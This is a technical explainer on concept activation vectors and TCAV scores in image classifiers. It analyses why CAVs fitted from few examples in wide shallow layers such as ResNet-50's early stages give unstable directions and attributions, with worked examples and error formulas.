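# The curse of dimensionality in concept activation vectors and the stability of concept attributions in shallow layers

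## How a concept activation vector is built and used to score a concept

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept a person can name, such as "striped". Researchers use CAVs to test whether a concept affects a network's decisions, such as whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to choose the label "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and the TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors"), and much later work on explaining networks in human terms builds on both.

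The method needs only a few dozen images that show the concept, and no retraining of the network. But in many image networks, a layer near the input outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers per image. A few dozen examples only loosely determine a direction in a space with that many dimensions, and scores based on that direction can be close to zero or change when someone repeats the analysis with other examples.

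### Activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one number per class, called the class output. The class output is higher the more strongly the network favours that class. The numbers an intermediate layer produces for an image are the image's activations at that layer. A layer produces the same number of activations, *d*, for every image of a given size, so each image is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A shallow layer is one near the input.

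The gradient describes how the class output responds to small changes in the activations. A photograph of a zebra produces *d* activations at a given layer. If we raise one of them by a tiny amount and hold the others fixed, the zebra output rises or falls slightly. The gradient of the zebra output at that layer is the list of these rates of change, one for each activation. It is also the direction in activation space along which the zebra output increases fastest. Software computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Because the network is not linear, the gradient generally differs from one photograph to another.

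### From example images to a direction

For the concept "striped", the procedure of Kim and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Collect concept examples, that is, photographs of striped things. They can come from anywhere, including an image search, and "striped" need not be a class that the network knows.
2. Collect reference examples, usually random photographs.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, the activations form a block: one channel per filter, and within each channel a grid of positions. Flatten the block into one long list, so that *d* is channels times height times width.
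4. Fit a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A linear classifier amounts to a flat boundary through activation space, with striped images (mostly) on one side and reference images on the other.
5. Take the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length one. This vector is the CAV.

The classifier is usually a linear support vector machine or a logistic regression. It rarely separates the sets perfectly, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) put its typical accuracy at 80 to 95 per cent in *Explaining Explainability*. Its accuracy on images not used to fit it measures the CAV's separability, which Kim and colleagues treat as a rough sign of whether the layer encodes the concept. In their tests, colours were easy to separate at every depth, while objects and people became easier to separate in deeper layers.

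The boundary depends on the reference examples as much as on the concept examples. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a short review that shares the original paper's title, gives the example of a CAV for "male" that actually detects people in suits, because nobody in the reference set wears one. An analyst can also make use of this dependence by choosing dotted and meshed textures as the reference set, so that the CAV for "striped" points away from other textures and not just from random photographs. A CAV applies only to the layer in which the analyst fitted it. Each layer has its own activation space, usually with a different *d*, so the analyst has to fit a new vector for "striped" in each one.

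### From a direction to a score

Once the CAV exists, the question about zebras becomes a small calculation. Start from the activations of one zebra photograph, move them a tiny step in the direction of the CAV, and see how fast the zebra output changes. That rate is the concept sensitivity. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the remainder of the network from layer $l$ up to the output for class $k$, and $v_{C,l}$ for the CAV of concept $C$. Then

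$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_{C,l}$$

where $\nabla$ marks the gradient and the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, the gradient for one zebra image were (2, −1, 0.5) and the CAV were (0.6, 0, 0.8). The sensitivity would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, so a step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra output by about 0.016. A positive sensitivity means that moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra output, and a negative one means that it lowers the output.

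The sensitivity is only a local rate of change. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out that a large sensitivity does not show how much the concept contributed to the decision, because moving along the CAV might raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

To get from single images to a whole class, Kim and colleagues count signs. If $X_k$ is a set of images of class $k$, the TCAV score is the share of them with positive sensitivity:

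$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for nine in ten zebra photographs. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means a step towards the concept usually lowers the class output. The sensitivity and the TCAV score are both concept attributions, which are numbers meant to express how much a concept contributes to a prediction.

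Kim and colleagues checked the score against a case in which they roughly knew the answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name into each picture as a caption, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The better a network did on these, the more it must have relied on the photograph rather than the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the photograph, and the TCAV score for the photograph concept was high. For cucumbers, both the reliance on the photograph and the score grew as the share of wrong captions rose. This is decent evidence that the score follows large differences in what a network uses, but photograph against caption is a coarse contrast, and the experiment was not designed to test what happens as the layer gets wider.

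### How wide the layers are

The main body of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many CAV studies use, has four stages (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). From each stage to the next, the grid of positions halves in height and width, which leaves a quarter of the positions, and the number of channels doubles, so the dimension of the activations halves. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over all positions (the final pooling), which leaves one number per channel.

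The table gives the sizes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It also gives the n/d ratio (the number of examples used to build the CAV divided by the layer's dimension) for sets of 50 and 100 concept examples, each with an equal number of reference examples.

| Output of | Channels × height × width | Dimension *d* | n/d, 50 + 50 examples | n/d, 100 + 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 256 × 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 |
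| Stage 2 | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| Stage 3 | 1,024 × 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Stage 4 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Final pooling | 2,048 × 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The image consists of 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and the first stage outputs more than five times as many. That stage has between 4,000 and 8,000 dimensions for every example. Even after the final pooling, there are ten or twenty for each.

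Studies typically use 50 to 100 examples per concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports an average of about 50 per concept in Broden, a collection of labelled images that many studies use. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) recommends at least 40 to 60, and *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) at least 60. Kim and colleagues got a sensible result from 30, finding images of arms more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Reference examples are easy to get, since any large set of unlabelled photographs will do, but someone has to find or label the concept examples. Raising n/d to 1 at the first stage would take some 800,000 images, well over half of the 1.28 million on which He and colleagues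 trained the network.

In ResNet-50, the shallow layers are nearly the same as the high-dimensional ones, but this is usually not true of transformers. An image transformer cuts the picture into square patches and carries one list of numbers per patch from layer to layer. In the Vision Transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), that list has the same length at every layer, which is 768 numbers in the paper's smallest version. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches, and the network adds one more list for the classification, so each of the 12 layers outputs 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. Some transformers have far more dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues give 1,049,600 for the last layer of EVA-02-L/14, more than ResNet-50 has at its first stage. If a transformer has the same number of dimensions at every layer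 and CAVs from its early layers are less stable than CAVs from its late layers, the number of dimensions cannot be the reason.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to CAVs when their own concept scores degraded most in shallow layers, which tend to be wider. Statisticians use the phrase for many difficulties that appear as the number of dimensions grows. Here it means only that *d* exceeds the number of examples by so much that many different directions separate the concept examples from the reference examples about equally well, with little basis in the data for choosing among them. This is a hypothesis about why the scores were bad, and the table alone does not establish it. Activations may vary appreciably in far fewer than *d* directions, in which case the effective dimension is lower and the problem is milder than the raw counts suggest.

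### Three things that can vary

When repeating a CAV analysis gives different results, the difference may come from the direction, the sensitivity for a single image, or the score for the class.

The direction varies because drawing new examples, or just rerunning the fitting procedure, moves the boundary. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this by fitting the CAV several times and averaging the cosine similarity between all pairs of results, which they call consistency. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept examples fixed, changed the reference examples 30 times and fitted support vector machines in ResNet-50. The average similarity over all concepts and layers was 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. Randomness in the fitting accounts for part of that spread. The same CAVs classified images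 with an average accuracy of 87 per cent, so a CAV can separate examples well without having a repeatable direction.

Any error in the CAV carries over to the sensitivity computed for each image. In the three-number example above, suppose a second run had produced the CAV (0, 0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity to the first is 0.48, slightly above the ResNet-50 average. The sensitivity becomes −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 instead of 1.6, so the same photograph now counts as evidence against stripes. A barely visible change to the image can also alter the gradient, so two almost identical photographs may get different sensitivities from the same CAV.

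The TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, and this affects its stability. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed the CAV, the sensitivity and the TCAV score separately, holding the concept examples fixed and increasing the number *N* of random reference examples. The variances of the CAV and the sensitivity fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is at or very near zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, compare the result in such cases to a coin flip that no amount of extra data will settle. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run, which suggests that the concept favours the class, and 0.5 in the next, which suggests that it has no consistent effect.

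The TCAV score can also stay the same when the sensitivities change, for example if every sensitivity in the class shrinks to a hundredth of its size but keeps its sign.

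## Why a few examples cannot fix a direction in a wide layer

A CAV for "striped" can change direction from run to run for two reasons. First, many boundaries separate the examples, and training a classifier produces only one of them. Second, the direction can be mostly sampling noise, even with a method that has only one solution, such as subtracting one average from another.

### Many boundaries separate the same examples

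Suppose a layer has three activations, and there is one concept example, (1, 0, 0), and one reference example, (−1, 0, 0). A boundary perpendicular to the vector (1, 0, 0) separates them. A boundary perpendicular to (1, 10, 0) separates them equally well, because that vector's dot products with the examples are also 1 and −1, yet the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. The examples have the same second activation, so they do not constrain the second entry of the vector.

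The same happens in any layer with more dimensions than examples. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for each example $x$, where $w$ is the vector at right angles to the boundary and $b$ is an offset. Requiring a score of exactly 1 for every concept example and −1 for every reference example gives *m* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, where *m* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of dimensions in the layer. If *m* is at most *d* + 1 and no example is a weighted average of the others (negative weights included), the equations have a solution, and the solutions form a space of *d* + 1 − *m* dimensions. For 100 concept and 100 reference images at the first stage of ResNet-50, that space has 802,617 dimensions, and every solution in it classifies all 200 images correctly.

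A perfect boundary would still exist if someone shuffled the labels so that half the striped images counted as references. A fitted classifier may not reach it, because penalties on long vectors and early stopping can lower training accuracy. Even so, a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the direction is right, or even that the layer encodes stripes, so Schrouff and colleagues test their CAVs on held-out examples. They draw 100 resampled datasets, refit the classifier ten times on each with shuffled labels, and accept a CAV only if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled versions perform as well.

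In practice, the training algorithm determines which of the equally good separating directions is chosen. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between the two groups, and its vector is always a weighted sum of the training examples. With 200 examples, the CAV therefore lies in a subspace of at most 200 dimensions. This choice is a sensible default, but it comes from the algorithm rather than the images, and a new set of examples spans a new subspace.

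Even in a space with far fewer dimensions, more than one direction can separate a concept's examples well. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. It shows two sets of vectors for the concepts "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", both of which pick out the right objects without a mistake. In one set, "red" and "sphere" add up to the vector for a red sphere, as they should, but in the other, "red" and "blue" can add up to it, even though the object is not blue.

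Stein and colleagues found a similar gap in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. On pictures of simple shapes, directions extracted by a matrix factorisation separated concepts with an average score of up to 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same directions predicted combinations of concepts with a mean average precision of 0.78, compared with 1.00 for averages of labelled examples and 0.57 for random directions.

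### How small errors add up

The examples fully determine the difference-of-means CAV, which is the average activation of the *n* concept examples minus that of the *N* reference examples. It equals the true shift δ, the difference between the average activations of all striped images and all reference images, plus an error *e* that arises because the number of examples is limited. We can calculate the typical length of *e*.

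Start with a single activation, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be its variance from image to image. The average over *n* independent concept examples misses the true average by an error with variance $\sigma_j^2/n$. For the reference examples the variance is $\sigma_j^2/N$. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up. The squared length of *e* is the sum of the squared errors over all *d* activations, so its expected value is

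$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the activations. (If the two groups have different covariances, the expression becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_C)/n + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_R)/N$.)

In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost always close to a right angle with any given vector, including δ. The true shift and the error then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the estimated CAV is the long side. The cosine similarity between the CAV and the truth is therefore about

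$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/n+1/N)}}$$

Suppose every activation varies independently with variance 1, so that tr(Σ) = *d*. Let the true shift have length 4, and take 100 examples in each group. This is a strong concept, because the true group averages lie four standard deviations apart and an ideal boundary would classify 97.7 per cent of images correctly. The table shows what happens as *d* increases and everything else stays fixed.

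| Dimension *d* | Expected squared length of the error | Cosine with the true shift | Agreement of two runs, all examples redrawn | Agreement of two runs, only references redrawn | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 400,000 | 8,000 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 54% |

Each activation has an error of about 0.14, which is small next to its spread of 1. But across 10,000 activations, these errors form a vector of length 14, while the true shift has length 4. At 400,000 dimensions, about the size of ResNet-50's second stage, the error has length 89 and the CAV is 87 degrees from the true direction.

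Statisticians studied this problem before CAVs were introduced. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, considered tumour data with thousands of genes and tens of patients. They showed that a classifier built from estimated class averages can perform as poorly as random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable, because small errors in the averages accumulate across the genes. The accuracies in the last column of the table come from their formula.

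Their analysis also helps explain why a CAV can classify well and still point the wrong way. With *n* examples in each group and unit noise, accuracy on new examples depends on how the squared length of the shift compares with √(*d*/*n*). The angle depends on how it compares with *d*/*n*, which is much larger in a wide layer. When the squared length falls between these two values, there are enough examples to train a good classifier but far too few to estimate the direction well. If we lengthen the shift in the 400,000-dimensional layer from 4 to 20, the CAV classifies about 98.5 per cent of new examples correctly but is still 77 degrees from the true shift. The CAVs from two independent runs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.05.

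A noisy CAV can still classify new images accurately because the noise in a new image is unrelated to the noise in the CAV. In the dot product, the two multiply into hundreds of thousands of small terms with random signs, which largely cancel, while the contributions of the true shift add up. High accuracy rules out a purely random direction, since Fan and Fan also prove that projecting the data onto almost any random direction classifies at chance level. But an accurate CAV can still be far from the right direction.

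Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the exponential growth of volume, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. Keeping data equally dense as dimensions are added takes exponentially more of it. The squared error of a CAV grows more slowly, in proportion to *d*, but the number of examples needed is still a burden when the concept examples have to be labeled by hand. To reach a cosine of 0.9 in the example, an analyst needs about 53 examples per group at 100 dimensions, 5,300 at 10,000 and 213,000 at 400,000.

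Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, put the calculation in a more general form. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which examples the analyst happens to draw, and derive its mean and covariance. For the difference-of-means CAV,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v] = \mu_C - \mu_R, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n} + \frac{\Sigma_R}{N}$$

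where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the true averages of the two groups. The trace of this covariance is the expected squared error from above. The full matrix also gives the error's likely directions: the CAV is most uncertain along the directions in which the images themselves vary most.

The result applies to more than one method. FastCAV, from Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept examples. When the two groups are the same size, this gives exactly half the difference of means, which has the same direction. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes the squared length of the vector, gives nearly the same direction when the groups are the same size and the penalty is strong.

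Schnoor and colleagues also predict how accurately a CAV will classify, assuming the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The predictions came close to the measured errors on synthetic data and in a small network for time series. However, the theory they use for ridge regression assumes more examples than dimensions, while a shallow layer has more dimensions than examples. The formulas for the difference of means do not require more examples than dimensions.

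### Agreement between runs can overstate accuracy

Nobody knows the true shift in a real network, so researchers measure consistency between runs instead. How much they learn from this depends on what they redraw for each run.

If both sets of examples are new each time, the errors of two runs are independent and only the true shift is common to both. Their expected agreement is then about

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/n+1/N)}$$

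which is the square of the cosine with the truth. This gives a handy rule for difference-of-means CAVs: take the square root of the consistency. An agreement of 0.07 between independent runs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27 with the true shift.

Often, though, the analyst has only one set of concept examples and redraws only the references. Both runs then contain the same error from the concept side, and the cosine similarity counts this shared error as agreement:

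$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}{\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/n+1/N)}$$

At 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between the CAVs from two runs is 0.54, although each CAV has a cosine of only 0.27 with the true direction. With groups of equal size, the cosine between runs cannot fall below 0.5, however wide the layer. It would be 0.5 even if the "concept" examples were random photographs and there were no true shift.

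Schmalwasser and colleagues used this kind of design when they measured an average similarity of 0.40 in ResNet-50. The formula does not apply directly to their support vector machines, but reusing the same concept examples in every run probably raised the average.

### Correlated activations and effective dimension

A few examples give a better estimate of the direction in a real layer than in the worked example, where every added dimension brought new noise but no additional shift. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image and have similar activations, so a concept that shifts one activation usually shifts its neighbours too.

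If a layer contained an exact copy of each of its activations, the dimension, the total variance and the squared length of the true shift would all double, so the cosine between the CAV and the true direction would stay the same. Width that comes from repetition therefore doesn't make the CAV less accurate, but it raises the raw count *d* just as much as width that comes from independent noise.

The effective dimension is an attempt to count only the directions that matter. The usual measure is the participation ratio. Take the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions, and compute

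$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*D* ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one line, to *d*, when the variance is equal in all *d* directions. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) describes *D* as the number of dimensions along which a cloud of activations varies significantly, and *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses it as the conventional baseline. *D* is often far below *d*. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (2023), deep learning may work partly because real data often lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

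If a layer has 400,000 outputs but its activations vary in only 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, then tr(Σ) is 100, not 400,000. The CAV then reaches a cosine of 0.94, as in the first row of the table. In this simple case, *D* replaces *d*.

Real eigenvalues do not stop so abruptly, and a long tail of small ones can make *D* misleading. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1,000 each, and the other 399,900 have variance 1. The participation ratio is then only about 2,500, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight. Yet the small directions together hold 80 per cent of the total variance, and so contribute 80 per cent of the CAV's expected squared error. What sets the angle is the squared shift relative to the total variance, $s = \|\delta\|^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, since the formula for the cosine simplifies to

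$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{s}{s + 1/n + 1/N}$$

*D* does not appear here, but it determines how similar two pure-noise CAVs are by chance. Their cosine similarity is typically around 1/√*D* in size and can be positive or negative. In a layer with an effective dimension of 25, a single pair of runs could have a cosine similarity of 0.2 by chance.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out what the effective dimension does for classification. They studied classifiers that use the difference of two averages, each taken over *m* examples. If the activations for the two concepts have the same overall spread, the error rate on new images of concept *a* is the tail of a bell curve beyond the value

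$$\mathrm{SNR}_a \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{\|\Delta \cdot U_b\|^2}{m} + \|\Delta \cdot U_a\|^2}}$$

where Δ is the shift between the two averages measured relative to the spread, $D_a$ is the effective dimension of concept *a*, and the terms with *U* measure how far the shift lines up with the directions in which each concept varies. A larger $D_a$ makes the denominator smaller and the classifier better. This looks like the opposite of a curse, but the formula holds the total spread fixed. Distributing a fixed amount of variance over more directions leaves less of it along any one line, including the line on which the classifier compares the two groups. The trouble in the worked example came from total variance that kept growing while the shift stayed the same.

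Sorscher and colleagues used ResNet-50's 2,048 final features to tell apart pairs of object categories, drawn from 1,000 that the network had not seen in training, such as "coati" and "numbat". Average accuracy was 98.6 per cent with five images of each category and 92.0 per cent with one. On raw pixels, five images gave about 66 per cent. A network with random weights reached only about 56 per cent, so training matters here much more than the number of features. A few examples can therefore separate groups well in a space with about 200 times as many dimensions as examples, but the direction they give may still be inaccurate, for the same reason as in the 98.5 per cent example above.

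Effective dimension also need not follow the number of outputs from layer to layer. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) compared brain scans with image-recognition networks. In the networks, the effective dimension of object categories rose across the early and middle layers, which drove the improvement in classification. In a network such as ResNet-50, the number of outputs falls across those layers, so a shallow layer may have the most outputs but a comparatively low effective dimension.

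St-Yves and colleagues also found that the distance between categories, relative to their spread, tends to fall as effective dimension rises. This relative distance corresponds to *s*, which sets the angle. They studied whole object categories, not concepts such as "striped" set against random photographs, so their results do not settle whether CAVs are worse in shallow layers. The results are still a good reason not to infer the answer from layer sizes alone.

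### What more reference examples can and cannot do

Reference examples cost almost nothing, so the natural remedy is to use more of them. Wenkmann and Garreau back the 1/*N* decline they measured with a proof. It covers logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the vector, and lets the number *N* of random references grow without limit while the *n* concept examples stay fixed. If $\beta_N$ is the fitted vector, their theorem states that

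$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\beta)$$

so for large *N* the fitted vector scatters around a limit $\beta_\infty$ in a bell curve, with a covariance of about $\Sigma_\beta/N$. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The reference distribution surrounds the average of the concept examples. In every direction from that average, some fixed share of references lies at least a small fixed distance away.
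2. The offset $\alpha_N$ of the classifier falls at the right rate as references come to outnumber concept examples, so that $N e^{\alpha_N}$ approaches a finite constant.
3. The fitted vector converges to a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
4. Extreme activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite, which is true whenever activations have an upper and a lower limit.

To derive the variance from the theorem, Wenkmann and Garreau add a technical condition that stops rare, very large errors from dominating the average. They consider the assumptions mild and check them numerically. In a wide layer, the assumption about surrounding needs the most care, because an activation that is zero for every image violates it. No reference lies to either side in that direction. The violation may matter little in practice, since the penalty keeps the relevant matrix in the proof invertible.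 The difference of means requires neither the theorem nor these assumptions. Its variance is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_R)/N$ for any *N*, which is the reference half of the error formula above.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. The shallowest layer that Wenkmann and Garreau report for ResNet-50 is the output of the second stage. They varied *N* from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value, and summed the variances of all the entries. The total was about 7.7/*N* + 0.10 for logistic regression and 7.2/*N* + 0.01 for the difference of means. For support vector machines it was 3.0/*N* + 0.49, so on this curve more than half of the variability at 10 references remained at 300. The theory has no constant term. The constant may come from randomness in the fitting procedure, which more references would not remove.

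The theorem holds *d* fixed, so it gives the rate at which the variance falls but not how large the variance is in a wide layer. Dimension affects the variance through $\Sigma_\beta$, or through $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_R)$ for the difference of means, and these can differ greatly between layers. The theorem also holds the concept examples fixed. The limit $\beta_\infty$ is the CAV for these particular 100 striped images and infinitely many references, so it still contains all the error from having only 100 striped images.

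In the worked example at 10,000 dimensions, with 100 concept examples throughout, the effect looks like this:

| Reference examples *N* | Agreement of two runs, only references redrawn | Cosine with the true shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Increasing the number of references from 100 to 10,000 would make the CAV almost perfectly repeatable, but it would still be 68 degrees from the true shift. An analyst who saw only the improved repeatability might reasonably conclude that the problem was gone. At 400,000 dimensions, the cosine between the CAV and the true shift could never rise above 0.06, however many references were added.

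Only more concept examples reduce the remaining error. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the reference procedure fixed and found that the CAV varied less as they added concept examples. This held in image, tabular and text models and in CLIP. They add that a larger set can still be poor if its images do not represent the concept well. The error formula also underestimates the error when the examples are not independent draws from all striped images. For example, fifty photographs of the same shirt contain much less information than fifty photographs of different striped things.

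More examples cannot solve the problem raised by the choice of references, because the average of the references, $\mu_R$, is part of the true shift itself in the formulas of Schnoor and colleagues. They call the choice of references "rather arbitrary" and use a deliberate attack to show how much the vector can affect the results. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, they searched one layer's activation space for vectors that push the sensitivities of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. Different choices gave clearly different distributions of sensitivities, and therefore different TCAV scores, for the same network.

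## What happens when the gradient is projected onto an uncertain direction

An error in the CAV can make an image's concept sensitivity too small or give it the wrong sign. A wider layer almost automatically makes the shrinkage worse, but whether it also makes sign errors worse depends on the gradient.

### Shrinkage and wrong signs

Let $u$ be the unit vector along the true shift δ, and let $\hat v$ be the estimated CAV, scaled to length one as in the definition of Kim and colleagues. We can split $\hat v$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

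$$\hat v = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, r$$

Here θ is the angle between the estimated and the true direction, and $r$ is a unit vector whose direction comes from the noise in the examples. For an image with gradient $g$, the sensitivity is

$$g\cdot\hat v = \cos\theta\,(g\cdot u) + \sin\theta\,(g\cdot r)$$

The term with $u$ is the true sensitivity multiplied by cos θ, so it shrinks as the CAV turns away from the true direction. The term with $r$ is zero on average but differs in every run. The sign of the score flips when the $r$ term has the opposite sign to the $u$ term and is larger in magnitude.

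The earlier worked example had unit noise, a true shift of length 4 and 100 examples in each group. We now add an image whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the true direction. A perfect CAV would give this image a sensitivity of 0.05. The estimated CAVs give the following sensitivities.

| Dimension *d* | Average sensitivity | Standard deviation between runs | Chance of a wrong sign |
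|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 8% |
| 400,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 8% |

The last column does not change because adding dimensions does not add noise to the sensitivity computed before the CAV is scaled to length one. The unscaled CAV is δ + *e*, and its dot product with the gradient is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 plus the random number $g\cdot e$. Each entry of *e* has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. Since the gradient has length 1, $g\cdot e$ also has a variance of 0.02, however many entries *e* has. The unscaled sensitivity therefore has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and a bell curve with these values has 7.9 per cent of its area below zero.

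Dimension enters only through the scaling of the CAV. The unscaled CAV has a typical length of $\sqrt{16 + 0.02d}$, which is 4.2 at 100 dimensions and 89.5 at 400,000. Dividing by this length shrinks the true part and the noise by the same factor. Because the length is positive, the division cannot change the sign of the sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues also note in *α-TCAV* that any positive rescaling of a CAV changes the sensitivity and its standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

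Relative to the average score, the sensitivities vary by about 71 per cent between runs in every row. The absolute variation is about twenty times smaller at 400,000 dimensions than at 100, but the average score is smaller by about the same factor, so the smaller variation does not mean better stability.

There is also a simpler way to see why dimension drops out. For a difference-of-means CAV,

$$g\cdot(\bar x_C - \bar x_R) = \text{average of } g\cdot x \text{ over concept examples} - \text{average of } g\cdot x \text{ over reference examples}$$

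The gradient reduces each example to a single number, so the sensitivity is an ordinary two-sample comparison between the averages of two lists of 100 numbers. An analyst needs about 270 examples per group to reduce the chance of a wrong sign to 1 per cent, whether the layer has 100 dimensions or 400,000. Getting the CAV to a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction would take 213,000 examples per group in the 400,000-dimensional layer.

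### Only the uncertainty along the gradient matters

The general formula for the variance of the sensitivity, for a fixed image $x$ with gradient $g$, is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(S(x)\big) = g^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w)\, g$$

where $\hat w$ is the CAV before scaling. For the difference of means this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(S(x)\big) = \frac{g^\top\Sigma_C\, g}{n} + \frac{g^\top\Sigma_R\, g}{N}$$

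An analyst can estimate $g^\top\Sigma_C\, g$ without computing the full covariance matrix, which has 160 billion entries for a layer with 400,000 outputs. The quantity is the variance of $g\cdot x$ over concept images, so it can be estimated from the same 100 values of $g\cdot x$ as the average.

An error in the CAV does not change the unscaled sensitivity if the error is at right angles to the gradient. In the three-number example from the first section, the gradient was (2, −1, 0.5). Adding (0.1, 0.2, 0) to the CAV changes the unscaled sensitivity by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, while adding (0.1, −0.2, 0), an error of the same length, changes it by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

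Schnoor and colleagues also give an upper bound on the variance of the sensitivity, which is the squared length of the gradient times the trace of the CAV's covariance. The bound is enough to prove that the variance falls as the number of examples grows, but it is very loose in a wide layer. At 400,000 dimensions in the worked example, the bound is 8,000 and the actual variance is 0.02. The two would be equal only if all the CAV's uncertainty lay along the gradient. So the total variance of a CAV, which many stability studies report, is a poor measure of how uncertain the sensitivity is.

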